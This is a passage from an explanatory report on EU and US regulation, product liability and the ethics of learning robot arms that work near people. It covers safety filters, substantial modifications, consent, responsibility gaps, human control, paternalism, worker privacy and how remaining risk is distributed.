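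| New Product Liability Directive (2024) | Covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 |

Which rules apply to a robot arm therefore depends on when it was sold. A factory that bought one in November 2026 can keep using it under the old machinery rules, but an identical arm sold in February 2027 has to meet all the new ones.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a machine that learns

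The Machinery Regulation allows machines to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer has to assess the hazards that are foreseeable when the machine reaches the market, including those from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. The control system then has to meet several conditions:

- The machine may not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning.
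- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received a stop command.
- The machine must be able to record data about the decisions of its safety software and keep them for a year. A log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload.

A verified safety filter fits the second condition well because its proof holds for any policy, while a budget for average contacts fits badly because it permits some contacts. But the regulation also allows for the possibility that current technology may not fully achieve its safety objectives, and the manufacturer must then come as close as possible. It is unclear how much risk this permits.

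The regulation requires manufacturers to prevent hazardous contact and the psychological stress that interaction with the machine may cause, but it sets no limits on contact force. Where relevant, a learning machine should also respond to people appropriately and tell operators what it is going to do and why.

Two other requirements make it hard to rely on a human supervisor. Emergency stops must be a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. Designers must also avoid, as far as possible, monitoring that requires long concentration. A manufacturer would struggle to meet either requirement if its safety plan was for a worker to watch the arm all day and stop it in time.

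The regulation excludes some learning robots, including machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. A university that trains such a robot beside volunteers has to rely on other rules to protect them. But a factory that builds a learning robot for its own production line counts as the manufacturer and has all of a manufacturer's duties.

### Independent checks of learned safety functions

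Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves. The Machinery Regulation makes an exception for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For these, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. If the learned safety function is built into a larger machine, the independent assessment covers only that function.

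The design of the robot arm therefore affects who has to check it. If a conventional program limits the arm's speed and a laser scanner detects people, the learned policy only chooses movements within those limits. The manufacturer can probably assess such an arm without a notified body, as long as suitable standards cover the safety devices. If the filter relies on a neural network to detect the worker's hand, that network performs a safety function and may need independent assessment.

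It is unclear whether this applies to a network that stops learning before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, interprets "self-evolving" to include reinforcement learning systems that are "frozen" after training, because their behaviour evolved during training. The opposite reading is plausible too, since a frozen network does not evolve while the machine is in use. The difference matters commercially because most trained networks in products are probably frozen.

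The European Commission is preparing a guide that may help. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission released four provisional chapters in November 2026. They cover cybersecurity and control systems, seating, vibration and overhead power lines. The editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. Even when finished, the Commission's guide will not be binding, because only the courts can settle what the regulation means.

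Notified bodies also have to decide how to assess a system that changes. One permitted procedure is to examine a sample of the product, which works well for a frozen network. Another is to examine the manufacturer's whole quality system, including how it designs and tests its products. The second seems more practical for an arm that updates every night, because a sample would be out of date by the next morning.

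### What a standard is worth in law

The limits on distance and contact described earlier come from standards, which are voluntary in the EU. A manufacturer can comply with the law in another way, but following a standard is often easier. If the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Publication by ISO alone does not create this presumption.

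That presumption has limits, because the Machinery Regulation lets authorities order a manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall a machine that meets every safety requirement but still presents a risk. For example, a handover robot that meets the contact limits for adults could still be too dangerous for a workshop that trains 14-year-olds.

Standards for learned safety functions have been slow to appear. In January 2025, the European Commission asked the European standards organisations for new machinery standards, including for AI safety features, with the most urgent due by January 2026. But according to the minutes of the Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), held that April, a representative of the standards organisations was not aware of any machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that few machines used AI for safety.

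The same minutes describe a dispute over international standards. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on public access to harmonised standards. The standards organisations then stopped offering standards for citation because of copyright concerns. They resumed with purely European standards that October, but problems with ISO standards continued. Most general machinery standards are now joint European and ISO standards, so the dispute affects much of the field.

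### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an independent assessment of that product. Two of the act's articles are especially relevant to interactive learning.

Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Cutting the power to a two-legged robot would not meet this requirement if the robot then fell on somebody.

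Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a system continues to learn after sale, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. Risky movements that the supervisor cannot see could create this kind of feedback loop, because the training data will contain no takeovers for them. Recording danger independently of the supervisor, as suggested earlier, would help break the loop.

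These articles will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Digital Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation itself, to apply by 2 August 2028. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. From January 2027 until those requirements apply, a learning arm will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules but no equivalent of Articles 14 and 15. A rehabilitation robot that counts as a high-risk medical device stays directly under the AI Act, whose requirements will apply to it from August 2028.

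The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, automation or better performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger people. The manufacturer of a handover arm could argue that a failure of the learned policy endangers nobody because the filter would stop the arm. The strength of that argument depends on the filter's proof and its assumptions.

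In another change that affects workplace training, EU countries may now allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery before sale, under a plan agreed with the authorities. The conditions carried over from the AI Act's existing rules on such tests include informed consent and oversight by qualified people.

### When an update creates a new machine

A robot that changes after its approval may need approval again. Under the Machinery Regulation, this depends on whether there has been a "substantial modification", which has to meet all of these conditions:

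1. Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has reached the market or entered service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The machine now needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes such a change, other than a private person modifying their own machine, takes on the manufacturer's duties. If a factory replaced the arm's software with its own learning program and then had to add a new safety scanner linked to the control system, the factory would have to reassess the arm and declare that it met the law.

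An overnight update that the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification under this definition, even if it makes the arm more dangerous. In that case, the manufacturer would instead have broken its duty to prevent hazardous changes. The definition also leaves open how to treat many small changes. If each update alters 0.1% of the arm's decisions, up to 25% could differ from the original policy's after 250 updates, and the manufacturer may have planned each update without foreseeing the total change.

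The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A planned change does not require a new assessment if the provider described it in the documents for the first assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration also lets makers of medical devices obtain approval for a plan that sets out future changes and the tests each change must pass. For a robot arm, such a plan might allow a new policy only if the filter stays unchanged and the policy passes a fixed set of simulated handovers. The Digital Omnibus does not list the AI Act's rule on planned changes among the provisions that the Commission must carry over to machinery, so it is unclear whether machine makers will get a similar procedure.

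### Compensation for a defective product

Machinery law is meant to prevent injuries, while product liability law determines who pays when one happens. Under both the old and the new directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The new directive helps people injured by learning systems. Covington (2025) reports that it explicitly covers AI and other software and allows claims for psychological harm. A person whose health suffered because a chatbot encouraged a delusion might therefore have a claim, although they would still have to show a defect and a medically recognised injury.

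Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to learn after sale. Under the old directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, that is still within the manufacturer's control.

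The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes new rights to access evidence, and presumptions that the manufacturer can rebut. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

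These rights depend on national laws, which all 27 EU countries must have in place by 9 December 2026. In June, only about a third had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

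### The employer's duty in the United States

US federal law focuses on employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires them to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a breach of this general duty, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must show that such a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

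OSHA has no standard specific to robots, though its general rules, such as those on machine guards, still apply. The US version of ISO 10218 is voluntary. But OSHA can use a voluntary standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it, so an employer who ignores the standard takes a legal risk.

The word "recognized" could make it difficult to apply the general duty to learning robots. The industry recognizes that a fast robot arm can break a finger, but it is less clear that it recognizes the danger of a policy that becomes riskier overnight. An employer's own records could settle the question, for example by showing that the filter had intervened far more often since an update.

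Injured workers in the US usually receive workers' compensation from their employer's insurance and in return cannot sue the employer for negligence. They can still sue the robot's manufacturer under laws that vary by state.

### Rules for humanoid robots

Regulators are still collecting basic information about humanoid robots. On 23 November 2026, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) asked the public which research on humanoids at work to prioritize. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that NIOSH's eight questions cover the most important hazards, realistic safety tests, and effects on trust and workload. NIOSH noted that software that can be updated or adapted may raise questions that cannot be fully answered from experience with older robots. The request proposes no new rules,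 and comments are open until 22 February 2027.

Local governments may act sooner. In September 2026, the supervisors of San Mateo County, California, voted 4–0 to advance a permit system for autonomous robots, but it still needed final approval. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *San Mateo County Advances Worker Protections for Autonomous Robots* (2026), businesses in unincorporated areas would have to disclose a robot's safety record and recalls. The proposal addresses battery fires more directly than any other physical danger.

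ISO is developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance. It was still a working draft in 2025. Publication would not make the standard compulsory, but it would give courts and regulators a clearer measure of what a careful manufacturer should do.

Safety disputes can reach the courts even without an injury claim. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleges that Figure AI dismissed him for raising safety concerns, including a warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot gashed a steel refrigerator door. Figure AI denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

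The allegations are unproven, and because the case is about retaliation against an employee, a verdict for Gruendel would not by itself prove that the robots were unsafe. Protection from retaliation still matters for safety, because a company's own engineers may be the only people who see the results of its impact tests.

### Who answers for an injury after an overnight update

Suppose a factory in an EU country where the new liability rules apply buys a handover robot in March 2027. Every night, the manufacturer's software retrains the policy on that day's handovers. One morning, the arm approaches faster than before, and the filter stops it because a colleague's hand is in the way. The worker, who has seen many unnecessary stops, presses an override button. The arm continues at full speed and breaks the colleague's finger.

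| Who | What they owed | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A robot that stays safe as it learns, and an override designed for predictable misuse | Compensation regardless of fault, and possibly a recall |
| Employer | A safe workplace, an up-to-date risk assessment and training | Penalties, and compensation under national rules |
| Worker who pressed the button | Reasonable care for colleagues and correct use of safety devices | Consequences under national law |

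The colleague's strongest claim may concern the restart button rather than the robot's learning. If a machine has to run with a protective device switched off, the Machinery Regulation normally allows dangerous movements only under reduced-risk conditions and only while somebody holds down a control. A button that restarts the arm at full speed after one press breaks this rule, so the court would have to presume the robot defective unless the manufacturer proved otherwise.

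The manufacturer might blame the worker, but this would probably not reduce what it owes the colleague. Under the new directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person even if someone else contributed to the accident. If the worker had broken their own finger, a court could reduce or refuse compensation. However, workers who see many false alarms predictably start to ignore them, and the manufacturer has to design for predictable behaviour.

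The employer should have noticed that workers were overriding stops and found out why. EU law also requires a special inspection of work equipment after events that could make it unsafe, such as modification work. It is unsettled whether an overnight software update counts as such an event. If it does, somebody might have to inspect the arm every morning. Compensation from the employer depends on the country. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance would pay, and the colleague could usually sue the employer or the worker only for causing the injury intentionally.

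The case becomes harder if the override was lawful and the new policy caused the injury. The manufacturer ran the training, so the update was within its control. If the factory had chosen the reward and trained the arm on its own computers, the manufacturer could argue that the factory had taken control of the update. If another company had combined the arm with the gripper and task, that integrator would normally be the manufacturer of the complete handover station, while the arm's maker could be liable for a defect in the arm.

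An injured person could also have trouble getting evidence. The Machinery Regulation requires records of decisions by safety software, which would show why the filter stopped the arm. It does not clearly require the manufacturer to keep every version of a policy that has no safety function. The decision records need to be kept for only one year, while an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim. Under the regulation, these records also serve exclusively to show authorities that the machine complies. It is unclear whether an injured person can obtain them through the new directive's rules on evidence, so the colleague's lawyer should immediately ask the manufacturer to preserve them.

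## Ethical limits on learning around people

A factory can obey every law on machinery and liability and still treat people unfairly. The law permits some risk, but does not settle who should be exposed to it, whether they should have a say in it, or who deserves blame when it leads to an injury.

### Exploring on people who did not agree

Exploration in a workplace resembles an experiment, and medicine has strict rules for experiments. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, argue that developers should adopt three of these rules when a technology poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing: obtaining better informed consent, keeping existing safeguards in place during tests, and reporting harmful events.

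One of their main examples is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off while testing its experimental software. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test, and the test removed a protection that an ordinary Volvo would have given her. The same principle would forbid engineers at the assembly bench from switching off a safety filter to make the arm learn faster.

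The blogger jefftk (2019), in *Experiments and Consent*, replies that the problem is harming people, not experimenting on them. Companies routinely run experiments without consent. UPS, for example, tested delivery routes and found that avoiding left turns was more efficient. If two options are both acceptable, trying each and comparing them should be acceptable too. On this view, Uber's mistake was to put a car on public roads when the car could not reliably recognise pedestrians.

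This argument works well for comparing two known options, but an exploring agent often tries actions that nobody has judged acceptable. A verified filter can partly solve this problem. If every movement it permits would be acceptable from an ordinary machine, the agent may reasonably choose among those movements at random. Without such a filter, the argument does not support exploration near people. Even with one, the arm may frighten or exhaust them.

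How much risk consent can justify also depends on who gives it. Research participants can ask questions, refuse and leave without penalty, so they can reasonably accept a small risk, such as a slow, blunt contact. But if the policy changes overnight, they haven't agreed to the new one. Asking them to consent to fixed limits on speed and contact energy would be more honest, because those limits hold for every policy.

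An employee may sign the same form because refusing could mean losing shifts or a promotion, and a signature given under that pressure isn't voluntary. There are still reasons to allow learning robots at work. Employers can fairly point out that many jobs involve some risk and that a robot may spare workers heavy lifting. They can also object that requiring unanimous consent would let one person block a machine that makes everyone else safer. But because workers may be pressured to sign, the employer should have to show that the learning arm is no more dangerous than a conventional machine for the same job. Workers should also have a collective say, and anyone who declines should get equivalent work.

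Passers-by usually don't know there is anything to refuse. A sign at the factory door would help only a little, because few visitors could tell from it what the arm might do. Facebook's emotional contagion study, published in 2014, had a similar weakness. The researchers changed the mix of positive and negative posts that 689,003 users saw, and argued that accepting the site's data policy counted as informed consent.

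US research rules allow a waiver of consent when the risk is extremely low and consent is hard to obtain, according to *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016). That standard is sensible for passers-by too, but someone other than the developer should decide whether a test meets it. A commentary in Fortune (2015) proposed review boards for self-driving cars that would include members of the public, lawyers and ethicists as well as the companies. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, argue that companies should share some of their test data with the public as compensation. Sharing data would make the exchange fairer but would not make a dangerous test acceptable.

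### Whether anyone is responsible for what an agent learned

People normally deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes nobody can foresee and control what a learning machine does. An operating manual usually transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do, but it cannot list behaviour that the machine has yet to learn. An agent that learns while it works will also inevitably make errors.

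Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Matthias argues that if blaming either would be unjust, society must give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

However, the manufacturer could have predicted that a robot free to change its gait might hit a child, and limited its speed, even without predicting the gallop. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, use this kind of indirect responsibility to deny that there is a responsibility gap. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash, but is to blame for having got drunk. If nobody made an earlier mistake, the harm was an accident and nobody should be blamed. They think the real problem is a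 "control gap", in which a machine can cause harm without the moral control it ought to have or imitate. People have a duty to close that gap, for example through safety engineering.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, finds too many responsible people rather than too few. In his example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own doesn't deserve blame, but he owes the parents an explanation because he caused a harm that he had a duty to guard against. By the same reasoning, the engineers, testers and interface designers behind a robot may all owe its victim an explanation.

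This approach offers an injured person more than a finding that nobody was at fault, but it is difficult to get anyone to answer for the injury. *Find the Gap* argues that the people behind a machine rarely have to answer to those it may harm, because modern organisations often cut the two groups off from each other.

Danaher (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because machines can relieve people of tragic choices. That may be true when every option is terrible, but it is a poor excuse when a robot arm breaks someone's finger because it moved faster than it needed to.

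### The supervisor who had one second

When responsibility is unclear, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame in a similar way, but this protects the technology rather than a person.

Aircraft autopilots show how this can happen even when no one is looking for a scapegoat. Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can count as having malfunctioned.

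Suppose a supervisor is watching the arm at the bench when it swings towards a worker's face. The impact comes one second after the first sign of danger. The arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop, so the supervisor has 0.6 seconds to notice the danger, decide and press the stop button. The supervisor presses it too late, and the company then says that a human was in control throughout.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, would reject that defence. They argue that a person who merely presses a button by reflex may have too little information or too few options to be in control. Meaningful control requires at least two conditions:

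- **Tracking:** the whole system, including its operators, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The danger to the worker's face is an overwhelming reason for the arm to stop. If only a supervisor can stop the arm, and the supervisor is too slow, the system fails the tracking condition. A filter that reliably detects faces and stops the arm in time would meet the condition for this hazard, even if the supervisor did nothing. A bench layout that kept faces out of the arm's path would also meet it, because the surroundings are part of the design.

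Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. The engineers may know that the arm is too fast for human supervision but assume that safety is the supervisor's job. The supervisor may accept that job but wrongly believe that the arm slows down near faces. Nobody then both understands the machine and feels responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders. To prevent it, people need training and assigned duties before the arm is switched on.

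Some supervisors may still deserve blame. They accept pay to keep watch, and one who looks at a phone exposes the worker to dangers that an attentive person could have stopped. A fair test is whether a trained, attentive supervisor would have prevented the injury. If not, the people who chose the arm's speed and relied on supervision to make it safe are mainly responsible. The supervisor may then deserve criticism for using the phone, but not blame for the injury.

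The Uber case is less clear-cut. The safety driver was distracted, and US investigators concluded in 2019 that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, so she deserved some blame. But Uber had disabled the Volvo's braking system and given her a monitoring task that people are known to do badly. Millar and Heppner note that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no charges.

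### Overruling a competent person

It is easier to justify a machine overruling a person to protect someone else than for that person's own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. An operator who steers a robot arm close to a colleague's hand puts the colleague at risk, so the machine may override the operator, even one who fully understands the danger.

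A machine that can refuse human commands still needs good evidence for doing so. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators shut off backup pumps that the automatic system had started, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. A machine that refused their command would have done better. But Elish emphasises that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so the operators were acting on misleading information. In the 737 MAX crashes, it was the automated system that acted on false information.

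Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that pilots defer to collision avoidance systems by default but can overrule them under agreed policies. A similar policy at the bench could require more than one person's command to make the arm less cautious when somebody else is within reach. The arm should also protect people by stopping wherever that is safe, because swerving could shift the danger from one worker to another.

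An operator working alone may want the arm to move faster near their own hand. Mill allowed a brief intervention even when people risk only themselves. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger, we may hold them back, because they do not want to fall into the river. The filter can likewise slow the arm first and show the operator what it detected. If the operator still wants to go faster, overruling them is paternalism in the full sense.

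There is a strong argument against paternalism in a private home. A disabled person who eats with the help of a robot arm may prefer that it move faster, even with a slightly higher risk of a bump. A designer who forbids the faster speed takes away some of that person's control over their own meal. It seems reasonable to let the person choose a speed within a range that excludes serious injury.

The argument is much weaker at work, because one person who accepts extra risk to hand over more parts can raise the pace the employer expects of everyone. Fixed limits protect colleagues from having to risk their hands to compete.

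### Watching workers in order to protect them

A robot that works close to people must track their hands, arms and heads many times a second. The same measurements can show how fast someone works, how often they rest, and perhaps whether they have started to limp. An employer could use these measurements to discipline workers or to guess at their health.

Many workers would reasonably accept being measured if it saved them from a crushed finger. Recordings can help an injured person prove what happened, but they can also harm the person who appears in them. After the Uber crash, news outlets repeatedly showed footage of the safety driver looking down. Elish describes how coverage soon began to focus on her as the cause, before investigators had published their first account of the software failures.

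Less intrusive sensors need not weaken the safety guarantee. A simple presence sensor could stop the arm whenever anyone came near its base, without recording anyone's posture. This rule is also provably safe, but in bench tests by Thumm and colleagues it prevented most of the arm's movement. Privacy therefore conflicts mainly with close, productive cooperation, which benefits the employer most.

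Where close cooperation is worth having, engineers can still collect much less:

- Depth sensors or radar can locate a body without recording a recognisable face.
- The controller can delete each position after use, since a reachable-set filter needs only a recent measurement and never needs a name.
- Safety logs can store the distance to the nearest person and the filter's decision instead of video.
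- Engineers can train forecasts of human movement on recordings of paid volunteers.

Learning gives a factory more reason to store data than the filter does. An agent improves by reusing past experience, and statistical error margins require recordings of how people moved. The factory should have to justify recording for these purposes separately, instead of describing all its recording as a safety measure. Workers' representatives could control access to the stored data and forbid its use for judging job performance.

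### Who bears the risk that remains

A robot can reduce the total number of injuries and still distribute them unfairly. Suppose a factory with 100 workers has two injuries a year, spread evenly, so each worker faces a yearly risk of about 2%. After the factory introduces robot arms that learn, there is only one injury a year, but it always happens to one of the four people who work beside the arms, so each of them now faces a risk of about 25%.

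Injuries at the factory have halved, and banning the arms would bring back the injuries they prevent, which is a serious argument for keeping them. But the four workers can object that everyone else became safer while they were put at greater risk. The employer should reduce their risk first, even if productivity then rises less. Rotating the job would spread the risk more evenly but would not make the arms safer, so it should not replace better protection.

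The limits also protect some people better than others. ISO set its contact limits for working adults, not for frailer people. The body widths built into the SARA shield leave out up to one person in 20, so an unusually large worker must disclose details of their body to get the protection others receive automatically.

Designers can sometimes avoid relying on personal data by giving everyone the protection that exceptional cases need. If the SARA shield treats every contact as possible clamping, it doesn't require anyone's hand width. In the bench tests, the arm then covered about 10 percentage points less of its path, which seems a reasonable trade-off if people's safety no longer depends on whether they have reported their size.

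Sensors can create a similar inequality. Uber's software failed to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian as she crossed the road with a bicycle. A detector trained mainly on standing adults might also miss a child, a wheelchair user or someone bending down. Developers should therefore report detection errors for each of these groups, because a good average can hide a high risk to people the training data left out.
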